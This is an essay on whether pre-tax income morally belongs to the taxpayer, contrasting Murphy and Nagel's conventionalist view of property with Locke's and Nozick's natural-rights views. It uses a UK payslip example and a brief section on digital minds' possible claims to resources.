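# Property as legal convention and the myth of a pre-tax ownership baseline

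## What property rights and a pre-tax baseline are

Property is the body of rules that settle who may use, control and dispose of things of value. Philosophers have long disagreed about where these rules get their authority. Some hold that people can own things before any law exists, and that the role of law is to protect what they own. Others hold that law and custom create ownership, and that without them people could possess things but not own them. The disagreement matters for taxation because it bears on whether a tax takes something that already belonged to the taxpayer.

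Section 8 of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, *Right to itemised pay statement*, requires employers to give each worker a payslip showing her gross wages, any deductions and their purpose, and her net pay. A worker in England who earns £742 a week in the 2026–27 tax year owes no income tax on the first £242, according to the government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*. *Tax and NIC rates and bands*, a table from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, gives the same weekly threshold for National Insurance, which helps to pay for state pensions and benefits. On the remaining £500, she pays £100 in income tax at the basic rate of 20 per cent and £40 in National Insurance at 8 per cent, so she receives £602. The philosophical question is whether the £140 deducted was ever hers.

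### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers have for over a century analysed ownership as several distinct relations, though in everyday speech it is one simple relation between a person and a thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* traces the analysis to the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who argued in 1913 that legal entitlements break down into simpler relations between people. A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it, and a claim-right when somebody else has a duty to her. She has a power when she can change other people's duties and liberties, and an immunity when they cannot change hers. The owner of a house has all four. She has a liberty to sleep in it, a claim-right that strangers stay out, a power to sell it, and an immunity against a neighbour declaring it his.

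In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven standard "incidents" of ownership, which include the rights to use a thing, to manage it, to take the income from it, to pass it on, and to be secure against expropriation. Ownership is therefore usually described as a bundle of sticks. Legislators and courts can expand one of these rights, restrict another, or transfer a third to somebody else, and we may still call the person who holds the rest the owner.

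A homeowner may live in her house, paint it or leave it empty, but planning rules often limit what else she can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of a building in a historic district, whose owner may use it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not replace it with a skyscraper. If public agencies made enough of these decisions for her, she would be closer to a steward than an owner.

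Her right to exclude people is strong, and she can call the police to enforce it at public expense. But it also has limits. A neighbour may have an easement, such as a right of way across the garden, and it will bind whoever buys the house from her. Some countries give walkers a right to roam over open land attached to a house. And if she stops paying her mortgage, the lender can take possession of the house and sell it.

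The rules on transfer let her sell the house, give it away or leave it in her will, but they must also settle who gets it if she dies without a will. Most people assume the house should then go to her children. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1848, thought this might or might not be a good arrangement but was "no consequence of the principle of private property". Duties can also pass to the new owner. In feudal England, a landholder might owe the king a supply of knights, and whoever held the land next would owe them too.

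The remaining stick is the right to income. If she lets the house, the rent is hers, less any tax on it, which raises the same puzzle as the payslip. One can describe the tax as a limit on the income stick, just as a planning rule limits the use stick. Or one can say that the income stick entitled her to the whole rent and the state then took some of it. She pays the same amount on the same day under either description, and we can't tell from any tax statute which is correct.

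The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics such as James Penner and Henry Smith have resisted the bundle metaphor, and that some theorists want to return to the colloquial idea of a substantial relation between a person and a thing. Many who keep the metaphor treat the right to exclude as the most important stick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the critics with evidence that ownership of ordinary movable things, like umbrellas and cars, has much the same content in very different legal systems. But I doubt that this dispute can settle the question about tax, because the fact that legislators set the extent of every property right doesn't show that they do no wrong when they reduce one.

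### Legal and moral entitlement

A person's legal entitlement is what she owns under the law in force and what she may do with it. A moral entitlement is a claim to a thing that others wrong her by ignoring, whatever the law. The two usually coincide, so it is easy to mistake one for the other, but a person can have either without the other. Slaveholders had legal title to human beings, meaning that the law recognised them as owners, but they had no moral entitlement to them. Thomas Aquinas argued that no human division of resources can prevail over the needs of the destitute. On that view, a starving man may have a moral claim to bread that legally belongs to the baker.

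Legally, the worker may spend the £602 on her payslip and has no right to spend the other £140. So those who say the £140 was hers must mean that she was morally entitled to it.

Even if she did, it would not follow that the tax was wrong, because people can sometimes justifiably override a right. Philosophers call overriding a right an infringement, and they call an infringement a violation only if it is wrong all things considered. A firefighter who breaks down the door of a house to reach a fire in the neighbouring one infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, though somebody may owe the owner a new door. A burglar who breaks down the same door violates the right. So the worker could think that the £140 was morally hers and still accept the tax because it pays for courts and police, though she will insist that the state justify every pound. A colleague who thinks the £140 was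 never hers can still object that the tax wastes money, say, or leaves badly paid people with too little to live on. A person's view about who owned the money therefore does not reliably show whether they support high taxes.

Taxation also differs from confiscation. A tax is a standing rule that applies to everyone who earns a wage, sells a good or owns a house, and people can look up the rate before they act. Confiscation is a one-off taking of particular holdings, as when officials seize one owner's house. One can believe that confiscation takes what people own and deny that ordinary taxation does, because the seized house belonged to its owner under the rules in force, while the worker's £140 was never at her disposal under those rules. Some measures have features of both. A one-off levy on every house above a certain value is a rule, but the owners could not have planned for it when they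 bought their houses.

### The baseline

A baseline is the starting point from which we count something as a loss or a taking. The worker has lost £140 if we measure from her pre-tax pay of £742, but nothing if we measure from the £602 she takes home. If the government raises the rate next April and takes £150, she will probably say that she is £10 worse off, measuring from this year's take-home pay. All of these sums are correct, but we cannot use them to decide which baseline has any moral importance.

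The pre-tax baseline is the assumption that what people hold before tax is morally theirs, so every tax needs justifying as a departure from it. The philosophers Murphy and Nagel (2002) reject that assumption in *The Myth of Ownership*, a book about justice in taxation. In his review of the book, titled *The Myth of Pretax Income*, the legal scholar Lawrence Zelenak raised the puzzle of how pre-tax income can be a myth when American workers can read the figure on their W-2, the yearly statement of their wages. But one can accept that the figure is accurate and still deny that it has the moral weight people give it.

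Even someone who accepts the pre-tax baseline also has some reason to be careful with the gross pay figure printed on a payslip. British employers pay their own National Insurance contribution on top of wages, which LITRG lists separately from the employee's. It is not deducted from gross pay, so the worker does not see it as money taken from her. Parliament could shift part of that charge to the employee, and if her employer raised her gross wage to match, her take-home pay and the employer's total cost could both stay the same while her apparent loss went up. A defender of the baseline can reply that the true starting point is everything the employer pays out, which may be right, but her payslip need not show that total.

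The main positions on whether the £140 was hers are as follows.

Property may be purely a legal convention, a set of rules that people follow because others do and that could have been different. In Murphy and Nagel's view, it is, and tax law is among the rules that determine what a worker owns, so a tax does not take anything she already owned.

Property may be a natural right, a moral entitlement that exists before any law or convention recognises it. John Locke argued in 1689 that people acquire such rights by labouring on things. On a view like his, a worker's gross pay can belong to her before the state makes any claim on it.

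Property may instead be a convention that still has moral force. People made the rules, including the tax rules, and could have made different ones. But once people live by the rules, the rules create moral claims that a government has to weigh before changing the rules.

### Why digital minds raise the question

A digital mind is a possible mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter morally for their own sake. If such minds existed, they too could have claims on resources, and those claims might be very strong. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans can from the same resources. Software is easy to copy and needs no food or housing. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and its designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. Shulman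 and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary.

On a simple utilitarian view, which tells us to maximise well-being, resources ought to flow to beings like that and away from us. Most people will object that the resources are ours. As Shulman and Bostrom note, deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good, often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as impermissible. This objection is the worker's complaint about her £140 on a much larger scale, and it has force if humans are morally entitled to what they now hold. If instead our entitlements depend on rules that could have been different, changing those rules in favour of digital minds might not take anything we already own. Anyone who says that humans hold their wealth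 legitimately needs to argue for it.

The case is hypothetical, and experts disagree about how soon it might become real. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that someone will have created one at 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already regard digital minds as likely or important, so these figures may well be too high.

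The respondents were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad told them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 at the latest, then asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent, but a minority gave much larger shares, which raised the mean to 23.1 per cent. Some of the doubters thought that nobody could build such a mind so quickly, or that no company would have a commercial reason to. Others suspected that "1,000 times the welfare of a human" has no definite meaning. But some respondents pointed out that a mind on faster hardware could fit far more experience into each hour, and that even a few such minds might account for most of the welfare.

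These answers concern a narrower possibility than the one Shulman and Bostrom describe. The survey question was about how much welfare a single mind can hold, while their definition of a super-beneficiary concerns how much welfare a being gets from each unit of resources. A digital mind that had no more capacity for welfare than a human but cost a few pence a day to run would fall far short of the survey's threshold, yet could still be a super-beneficiary in their sense. Large numbers of minds with modest capacities might also make the same claim on human wealth. Respondents were less sceptical about this collective capacity, and their median estimates were that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

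## The view that pre-tax income has no moral standing

If the £140 that the worker paid in tax was never hers, we need to explain how the other £602 came to be hers. Legal conventionalists answer that she owns whatever the law, including tax law, assigns to her, and that there is no property apart from the law. This idea is much older than the modern income tax.

### Bentham and Hale

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) held that property arises with law and would disappear without it. He observed that ownership leaves no visible mark on a thing. A merchant can own cloth in the Indies while wearing a coat that belongs to someone else, and he may have to account to another man for a meal he has already digested. Bentham thought the cloth is the merchant's because he has a settled expectation of benefiting from it, and that only law can make such an expectation secure.

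Bentham considered the objection that a hunter can expect to keep his catch without any law. He replied that a hunter who hides his prey in a cave keeps it only until somebody finds the cave or overpowers him. If several hunters agree to leave one another's catch alone, Bentham was willing to call that agreement law. Using "law" this broadly makes his thesis easier to defend but also weaker, because hunters can follow a custom without a legislature or court. His reply therefore supports the claim that property depends on convention better than the claim that it depends on the state. David Hume also held that property depends on convention, and he thought the convention binding.

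Bentham held this view, but in *Principles of the Civil Code* he still told the legislator to maintain whatever distribution of property he found. The man who worked the land owned it in America, rented it in England, was tied to it in Hungary and was himself a slave in Russia, and Bentham thought the principle of security favoured preserving all four arrangements. He argued that taking one group's property frightens everyone else, and that a legislator who did so to equalise fortunes would have to do it again, because they would be unequal by the next day. Bentham allowed legislators to reduce inequality, but thought equality should give way where it conflicted with security.

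Few readers now will accept a principle that protects a Russian landlord's hold over his slaves, but Bentham's position is still a useful warning against inferring a policy from conventionalism. He wanted to leave fortunes alone because he expected misery and idleness to follow if legislators disturbed them, not because he thought the fortunes belonged to their owners before there was any law.

The American law professor Robert Hale applied the same idea to market incomes. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to keep the peace, enforce contracts and mostly leave the market alone. Carver said that protecting property meant stopping people from using force against owners. Hale objected that the state also stops people who use no force. For example, a man who peacefully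 takes a bag of peanuts breaks the law unless he pays the owner five cents.

A man with no money cannot legally eat nearly all the food in the country, because somebody owns it and the state will stop him from taking it. He cannot grow his own because somebody owns the land, or make goods to sell because somebody owns the machinery. So he takes a job on terms that some employer will accept. Hale called this coercion. He also used the word for a worker's threat to quit, since an employer who raises wages to keep her staff is giving way to pressure too. He did not mean it as a criticism in either case.

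Hale saw income as the price people get for not using the powers they hold over one another. A landowner can have the state keep others off her land, a saver can spend her money instead of investing it, and a worker can stay at home. Carver had explained wages by the worker's productivity. Hale thought productivity was another name for bargaining strength, because Carver measured it by how far output would fall if the worker left and the employer had to make do with a replacement.

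Hale's account fits rents and dividends better than wages, because he conceded that the law neither creates nor destroys a worker's power to withhold her labour. Someone who believes in natural property rights can use this concession to argue that a person owns her work before any statute exists, and so owns whatever others give her for it. But the amount they give her depends on what her employer owns and on her other ways of making a living, and legislators can change both.

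According to the critique *Are Markets Coercive?*, the essay has recently found new readers among progressive legal scholars and conservative opponents of liberalism, who both use it to indict capitalism. Hale's argument alone does not support that charge, because he thought that nearly all incomes were coercive in his sense and that many of them might be justifiable.

### Murphy and Nagel's argument

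Most employees think of gross pay as their own money, an unreflective belief that Murphy and Nagel call everyday libertarianism. According to a blog post called *On Everyday Libertarianism* (2025), an employee gets used to thinking of her legal entitlement as a gross figure. She then comes to feel that she morally deserves that figure, because it is the one her employer quoted and so the one she worked for.

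She is right that her contract obliges her employer to pay out £742 for the week. But a contract between the two of them can't settle how much of that sum she may keep, any more than a contract to sell a car can exempt the buyer from the speed limit.

Reason's *Property Wrongs* (2003), a hostile review of Murphy and Nagel's book, quotes their denial that pre-tax income and wealth are people's own "in any morally meaningful sense". The denial extends to wealth because people buy houses with income, and they earn that income, borrow against it and inherit it under the same body of law. Someone who gives up the baseline for wages therefore has no clear reason to keep it for houses and savings.

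Their central argument has six steps.

1. There is no market without government. Money, banks, companies, patents and stock exchanges all depend on a legal system.
2. There is no government without taxes.
3. So nobody could have a modern market income in a world without taxes.
4. So people cannot be entitled to all of their pre-tax income. If everyone kept all of it, there would be no government, and then no income to keep.
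5. The most that people can be entitled to is what they would have left after tax under a legitimate system, supported by legitimate taxation.
6. So we cannot judge whether a tax is legitimate by comparing it with pre-tax income.

In *The Myth of Pretax Income*, Zelenak condenses the first four steps into one argument. Pre-tax income is income in the absence of taxes, and without them there would be anarchy, so everybody's pre-tax income is zero. The worker's gross pay is £742, not zero, but she can imagine keeping all of it only if she assumes that other people go on paying their taxes. If Parliament exempted her alone, she would take home £742 and hardly anything else would change. This is probably the case she has in mind when she looks at her payslip. If Parliament exempted everybody, there would soon be no courts to enforce her contract and no reliable currency to pay her in, and nobody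 can say what she would earn.

Murphy and Nagel's use of "legitimate" in the fifth step avoids the claim that people are entitled to whatever the current law leaves them. An unjust tax system might leave someone with more or less than she should have.

The fourth step, however, rules out only an entitlement to all of one's pre-tax income, so someone could accept it and still claim nine-tenths. Critics go further and deny that needing the state to earn an income cancels any part of one's claim to it. To reach the fifth step, Murphy and Nagel also need the premise that ownership itself depends on the rules. Readers often mistake this premise for a simpler one about paying the state for its services.

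### Paying for services or defining ownership

A blog post from The Political Quarterly tells a parable about a trader at a council-run market. She looks at her takings, sees that a tenth will go in fees, and thinks she could have packed up a couple of hours early and still come out ahead. She forgets that without the council's facilities she would have had no market to sell in.

The easiest lesson to draw is that taxpayers owe the state for what it provides. On this reading, the worker owned her £742 but owed £140 for courts, roads and police. In *The Cost of Rights* (1999), Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein similarly pointed out that all private rights cost the public money.

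This is a weak reply to the everyday libertarian because it concedes that the money was hers. She can then ask for an itemised bill. If her share of the courts and roads comes to £90, the state has overcharged her by £50, and if some of the money supported a stranger on the other side of the country, it is hard to see how that was a service to her. She might add that she never ordered most of these services. The parable also depends on the council actually running the market, so it could not justify taxes imposed by a kleptocratic government that provided nothing.

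Murphy and Nagel's argument is better understood as a claim about what ownership is. *Mine Alone?*, a draft paper on natural property rights, explains the point with children who are playing basketball and thinking of switching to a game with different rules. The child who has the ball cannot complain that the switch would take it from him, because being "in possession" is a position within basketball that no longer exists when the game stops. The children may have good reasons to carry on with basketball, such as enjoying it more or not having time to set up the field again, but his having the ball is not one of them.

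If a woman owns her house only because a system of property and tax law makes her the owner, she cannot object to a proposed change in that system by saying that the house is hers. She has to show that the present rules are better than the proposed ones, and other people can give their own reasons, which count equally.

*Mine Alone?* distinguishes this from the argument, familiar from speeches by Elizabeth Warren and Barack Obama, that rich people did not build their businesses on their own. In the basketball case, the equivalent argument would be that the other children helped keep the game going and so deserve a turn with the ball. Perhaps they do, but that is a further moral claim, and the point about possession holds even if the other children contributed nothing.

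Murphy and Nagel can therefore avoid arguing about what taxpayers owe the state for its services. Anyone who defends taxes as payment for services concedes that they infringe a right and then tries to justify the infringement. On their view, tax law helps to define ownership, so the tax infringes no right. The state then does not have to match each person's tax to what she received, and it can spend the money on strangers if a just system would do so.

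The analogy works only if owning a house is like having possession of the ball in a game. A believer in natural property rights will say it is more like having brought the ball from home, since the child who brought it can take it away again whatever game the others choose. A writer for Mises Wire makes this objection, accusing Murphy and Nagel of confusing legal rights with moral ones. They can seem too confident about whether law settles who is morally entitled to a house, since they describe the conventional nature of property as perfectly obvious.

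*Mine Alone?* disagrees with them that this is obvious, and argues for the missing premise. To own something is to have a kind of authority over other people. When a homeowner invites someone to a party, she makes it permissible for him to come in, and until she does, he has a duty to stay out. Somebody who acquired land without a social practice to recognise the acquisition would be appointing herself to authority over everybody else. No familiar theory of political authority allows a ruler to do this. Theories based on consent, gratitude, fair play or a duty to support just institutions all require an existing practice, because subjects cannot be bound to obey when they have no way of knowing whom to obey or about what. Strangers who come across the land have the same difficulty, because many different boundaries and lists of forbidden uses might be reasonable, and without a shared practice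 they cannot tell which to respect.

A libertarian might answer that the arrangement is fair because everyone has the same power to acquire things. But people can have equal power over each other and still have too much of it, as they would in a marriage where each partner could veto anything the other wanted to do.

The argument about authority seems to me stronger than the claim of obviousness, though it does not cover every case. *Mine Alone?* leaves room for rudimentary rights, and a stranger hardly needs a social practice to see that he should not snatch an apple from someone's hand. The argument makes it difficult to defend a natural right to a salary or a pension fund, where the details are exactly what is in dispute. As with Bentham's hunters, the practice need not be a law, so a legal conventionalist has to add that in a modern economy the law is the practice that decides who owns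 a bank balance.

### One wage under two laws

Pre-tax income also depends on whether the law charges National Insurance to the employer or the employee, which is a reason to doubt the pre-tax baseline that doesn't rely on any theory of authority. Suppose employing somebody costs an employer 100 in total, of which the government collects 20. The wage is 100 if the law charges the tax to the employee and 80 if it charges the employer, although the employee takes home 80 either way.

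| | Employee pays the tax | Employer pays the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's total cost | 100 | 100 |
| "Pre-tax income" | 100 | 80 |
| Tax on the employee | 20 | 0 |
| Take-home pay | 80 | 80 |
| Government revenue | 20 | 20 |

Everyone is equally well off under the two laws. But if pre-tax income morally belongs to the employee, the first law takes a fifth of what she owns and the second takes none of it. She would therefore have a grievance under the first law but not the second, even though the laws differ only in whom the government bills.

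The example compares two settled systems. If Parliament moved the tax between employers and employees overnight, existing contracts would keep wages fixed for a while, and one side would gain at the other's expense. Wages might never adjust fully. But the example requires only that two systems could differ solely in the label.

A defender of the baseline who retreats to the full 100 has to explain what is special about that figure, since so many other laws affect it. Suppose the employer can pay 100 because it holds a drug patent. If Parliament shortens the life of patents, rivals begin to make the drug, and the employer will now pay only 90. With the tax still at 20, the employee takes home 70. If Parliament instead leaves patents alone and raises the tax to 30, she also takes home 70. The defender has to say that the higher tax took 10 from the employee and that the change in patent law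 did not, unless the defender is prepared to say that the employee had a right to the old patent law.

One could reply that nobody has a right to have customers keep paying a high price for what she helps to make, but that once they have paid for her work the money belongs to her, and a tax takes it away. Anyone who makes this reply must explain why the whole 100 became hers at the moment of payment when, under the law in force, 20 of it was to go to the government. Saying that it became hers because she earned it assumes the pre-tax baseline again.

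### What happens to tax fairness

Economists and politicians have proposed several tests for whether a tax is fair, and most compare what people pay with what they had before paying it. If Murphy and Nagel are right, we cannot use such comparisons to determine whether a tax is just.

Under the benefit principle, governments should tax people in proportion to what they gain from government. To measure that gain, we have to know how a person would have fared without a government, which is presumably very badly. Almost everything she has then counts as a gain, whether she is rich or poor, and the principle would allow almost any tax bill. Measuring only the benefit of a particular service, such as an extra police patrol, would take the rest of the legal order for granted, including the property law that made some people rich enough to need the patrol.

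The principle of equal sacrifice, which Mill favoured, requires each taxpayer to give up the same amount of welfare. How much each person should pay depends heavily on how welfare varies with income. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount. Someone with income *y* who pays tax *t* then loses log(*y*) − log(*y* − *t*), which is the same for everyone who pays the same percentage. If a person on £20,000 pays £4,000, a person on £100,000 should pay £20,000. If extra income adds less to the welfare of the rich than the logarithm implies, the tax becomes progressive, meaning that the percentage rises with income. If welfare is −1/*y*, for instance, and the person on £20,000 still pays £4,000, the person on £100,000 should pay about £55,600.

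So people who agree about equal sacrifice can disagree about whether the rich should pay a fifth of their income or more than half. Murphy and Nagel object to both calculations because each starts from incomes of £20,000 and £100,000 as if the difference needed no explanation. Suppose the second person earns more because the law keeps people like the first out of the better jobs. Equal sacrifices would then carry that injustice into their after-tax incomes.

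Hale had seen the same mistake in the principle of ability to pay, which judges taxes by what people hand over and ignores what they have left. He compared this to judging a streetcar conductor only by the change he gives. A conductor who gives $4.95 to a passenger who paid with a five-dollar bill and five cents to one who paid with a dime has charged them the same fare, but he seems to favour the first if we look only at the change. Hale then imagined one man with an income of $10,000,000 and another with $10,000, neither of whom needed the money as an incentive to produce anything. A tax of $9,990,000 on the first and nothing on the second seems monstrous, but Hale regarded it as the change due on the incomes that the law had given them. He allowed that something else might justify the difference between them. A rich man may suffer more from losing comforts he is used to than a poor man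 gains from getting them, and someone who paid full price for an asset has a better claim to sympathy than someone who paid nothing.

Most public finance textbooks include two other standards. Horizontal equity requires people with the same pre-tax income to pay the same tax, and vertical equity requires suitable differences between people whose pre-tax incomes differ. If half the firms in a country operated under the first law in the table and half under the second, vertical equity would raise the question of whether workers on 100 should pay a fifth of their income while workers on 80 pay nothing, even though all the workers are equally well off. Murphy (2005) rejected both standards in *Book symposium* because they start from pre-tax incomes, which the tax system itself helped to produce. He wrote in *Taxes, Property, Justice* that to call either a flat tax or a progressive tax just is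 to offer "an answer to a meaningless question".

The view that pre-tax income has no moral standing challenges arguments on the left as much as on the right. In 2002 American conservatives, including President Bush, were praising Russia's new 13 per cent flat tax, while their opponents defended graduated rates as fairer. In *Tax Justice Reconsidered*, published by Project Syndicate, Nagel and Murphy complained that supporters and opponents of tax cuts were making the same mistake of debating how to share out a burden without asking what kind of society the taxes were meant to bring about.

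Murphy and Nagel's slogan for the alternative is "Outcomes, not Burdens". Suppose a society has two people, with pre-tax incomes of £20,000 and £100,000, and its public services cost £42,000. A progressive tax of 10 per cent on the poorer person and 40 per cent on the richer one pays for the services and leaves them with £18,000 and £60,000. A flat tax of 50 per cent raises £60,000, and if the government divides the £18,000 left after paying for services equally between them, they end up with £19,000 and £59,000. The poorer person is £1,000 better off under the flat tax, although her tax rate is 50 per cent instead of 10. The two people might work less under one system than under the other, and Murphy and Nagel would count that too, since it also affects how everyone ends up.

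Murphy (2005), in *Author's response to the commentators*, held that governments should decide how to treat gifts, inheritances and capital gains by asking what each rule contributes to an efficient and just distribution of welfare. People usually argue about whether inheritance tax is unfair because it taxes the same money twice. On Murphy's view, if the tax helps bring about an efficient and just distribution, it is no objection that the dead person had already paid income tax on the money.

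### What the taxpayer can still object to

The reviewer for Reason magazine thought Murphy and Nagel had defended a view only a little gentler than the despotism of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that rulers should have almost unlimited power. If people own only what the state leaves them, it may seem that they would have no grounds for complaint if it left them nothing.

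But this does not follow from the argument, because the worker can still appeal to other values. *Taxes, Property, Justice* lists liberty, welfare, opportunity and personal responsibility among the things a just economic system has to secure. She could object to a 100 per cent tax on grounds of liberty, because it would leave her without the means to run her own life. She could object to a surtax on people of her religion because it treats them as inferiors. And if she and her brother had the same chances and she chose to work longer hours, she could argue on grounds of responsibility that a just system would leave her with more. But she can't argue that the money was already hers and that this by itself counts against the tax.

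Political theories weigh these values differently, so Murphy leaves open whether the best system would have high or low taxes. A conventionalist who thinks that liberty requires large private fortunes can defend very low taxes, but she has to do so by appealing to liberty.

Desert is a harder case, because everyday libertarians are most likely to have it in mind. Murphy replied to the commentators that market incomes reflect inherited capital and luck as well as productive effort, so gross pay is a poor measure of what anyone deserves. This leaves room for the view that hard work deserves some reward, but that view would be about how much more the hard worker should have after tax. Murphy also accepted that people's reasonable expectations limit how a government may put reforms into practice, which was a milder form of Bentham's worry.

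Critics have also used another concession in the book. The Mises Wire article quotes Murphy and Nagel's description of deontological theories, which derive property rights partly from each person's sovereignty over herself. They say such theories are likely to include some presumption of natural entitlement, which a government must override with other considerations before it can justify taxing what people have. The critic takes this as an admission that the real question was never settled. I think he is right about the six-step argument on its own, because anyone who already believes in natural property rights can accept that there would be no salaries without taxes and keep her belief. To change her mind, a conventionalist needs something like the argument about authority, or an explanation of why the belief is so common if it is false.

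### From tax law to private law

In *The artificial morality of private law*, Murphy (2020) says more about why people find the belief so natural. Private law governs dealings between individuals and includes property, contract and compensation for injuries. Murphy observes that the public commonly takes property and contract law to reflect moral rights that people have over their things and under their promises. He adds that philosophers are mostly sceptical about natural property rights, and he calls the popular view an illusion in his subtitle.

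If property is a legal convention, the case against the pre-tax baseline extends well beyond tax. The rules on what counts as a binding contract or who may inherit a house also help determine gross pay, and legislators can judge those rules, as they can a tax, by whether they are part of a just system. In a Boston Review essay responding to economists who attack the American tax system as unfair, Murphy argues that a just society "won't be won by arguing about taxes alone".

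One reason to resist this view is that private law closely resembles morality. A landowner can sue a trespasser who crossed her field, and the court will find that he wronged her in particular, even if he left nobody worse off. Many legal theorists infer that such rights and duties must rest on moral duties that people owe to one another regardless of the consequences. In *Purely Formal Wrongs*, Murphy (2020) rejects this inference. Legislators and judges may have created a strict right against trespass because clear boundaries are useful to everybody, much as the rules of chess forbid a player to take back a move even when nobody would mind. On Murphy's view, the trespasser has committed a legal wrong, but whether he has done anything morally wrong is a separate question.

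That separation raises a difficulty about theft. Most people think that a man who takes his neighbour's bicycle wrongs her morally as well as legally. If the legal wrong is purely formal, Murphy needs another reason why the man should not take it. He might appeal to the harm to her, or to the value of a system in which people can rely on keeping their possessions. Those reasons are good enough in most cases, but they are weaker when the neighbour is rich, never rides the bicycle and would not notice it was gone. Murphy himself describes the moral significance of the law's rights and duties as an interesting and difficult question.

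## The view that property rights exist before law

People who believe in natural property rights think the thief wrongs his neighbour because the bicycle is hers, and that legislators who forbid theft recognise her right without creating it. They think people are born without possessions but with the power to make unowned things their own and pass them on to others, and that governments must respect the results. So they would say the worker's £742 was hers, because her employer owned the money and gave it to her for work that was hers to sell.

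### Locke on labour

Locke believed that God had given the earth to everyone in common. The royalist writer Robert Filmer had earlier argued that under common ownership, nobody could take even an acorn without the consent of everyone else. Locke answered that people would have starved waiting for that consent.

Locke argued instead that each person owns herself, and therefore her labour. When she gathers acorns under an oak, she mixes her labour with them, so nobody else can take them without also taking something of hers. He thought that if gathering the acorns did not make them hers, then carrying them home, boiling them or digesting them could not either. He also thought that land belongs to whoever tills and plants it, for the same reason.

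Locke put two limits on this power. People may take only what they can use before it spoils, and they must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition that philosophers now call the Lockean proviso. A man who takes a long drink from a river meets this condition because plenty of water remains for everyone else. The spoilage limit mattered less once people used money, since gold does not rot, and Locke thought that by agreeing to use money people had accepted unequal fortunes.

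The image of mixing labour with things is a weak argument by itself. Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who did most to revive Locke's theory, asked why someone who pours her tomato juice into the sea should gain the sea rather than lose the juice. Locke also argued that labour accounts for at least nine-tenths of the value of what land produces. This argument gives the farmer a good claim to the value she added but a weaker one to the land itself.

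A harder problem is that the proviso may forbid anyone from ever taking land. Suppose that one day someone finds no good land left to take. Whoever took the last plot broke the proviso by leaving that person nothing. But then the second-to-last taker also broke it, by leaving the last taker no land he could permissibly take, and the argument repeats all the way back to the first farmer. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, accepts a similar conclusion, arguing that taking natural resources always leaves others worse off in a way the proviso forbids, so nobody owns any.

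Nozick avoided this problem by weakening the proviso to require only that an owner not leave others worse off than they would have been if the thing had stayed open to everyone's use. The latecomer has no land, but she lives among farms and shops that would not exist if nobody could own land, so she may have no complaint. The proviso still applies after the first taking. If every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes for the water. *A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation*, a 2022 draft, defends much tighter limits on the ground that any natural right to take things must derive from a right to preserve oneself.

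Locke did not think that every tax takes what people own. He wrote that those who enjoy a government's protection should pay their share of its costs, provided they consent, and he counted the consent of a majority or its representatives as enough. By that standard, a worker who voted against the governing party has still consented to her £140 of tax, though she probably would not call it consent.

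### Nozick on earnings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick set out three principles that determine what people are entitled to. The principle of just acquisition covers how someone can come to own an unowned thing. The principle of just transfer covers how she can pass it on, such as by sale or gift but not under threat. The principle of rectification covers what people owe one another when someone has broken either of the other two. Under this theory, whether a person is entitled to a holding depends entirely on how she got it, so nobody can judge a distribution unjust from who has how much alone.

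Nozick's best-known example concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It begins with whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick concluded that the new distribution must also be just, because everyone was entitled to the money they started with and the fans chose to spend some of theirs on basketball. A government that wants to keep the old pattern will have to take the money back or stop people from spending it as they choose.

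On this theory, the tax on the payslip looks like a taking. If the worker's employer was entitled to the £742 and freely agreed to pay it to her, she is entitled to all of it, and no one else has a claim to the £140. Nozick went further and compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. If she works 35 hours a week, she spends over six and a half of them earning the £140. She could work less, but Nozick thought this only made the tax more arbitrary. Someone who likes looking at sunsets can enjoy them without earning anything, and so pays nothing towards helping the poor, while someone who likes the cinema has to earn the price of a ticket and is taxed on those earnings.

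In the Chamberlain example, Nozick lets us choose how much money the fans start with, but he assumes they own it in a way that lets them hand it over untaxed. If a just starting distribution came with a rule that a fifth of every payment goes to the government, Chamberlain would end the season with $200,000 and no one would have upset the pattern. Murphy and Nagel would say that Nozick built the pre-tax baseline into the example. He can reply only by showing that people own things in a way that excludes such a rule.

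Many of Nozick's critics have supposed that he did this by assuming that people own themselves. Brennan and van der Vossen (2017), in *The Myths of the Self-Ownership Thesis*, point out that the term "self-ownership" occurs only once in Nozick's book. On their reading, he mostly took arguments for a larger state and asked whether they would also justify things that no liberal accepts. For example, people on the left often say that workers should have a say in decisions that affect their lives. A woman's decision about which of four suitors to marry deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. This method challenges particular arguments for redistribution, but it doesn't show that the worker owns her gross pay, because someone can have good reasons for the tax that have nothing to do with who should have a say in which decisions.

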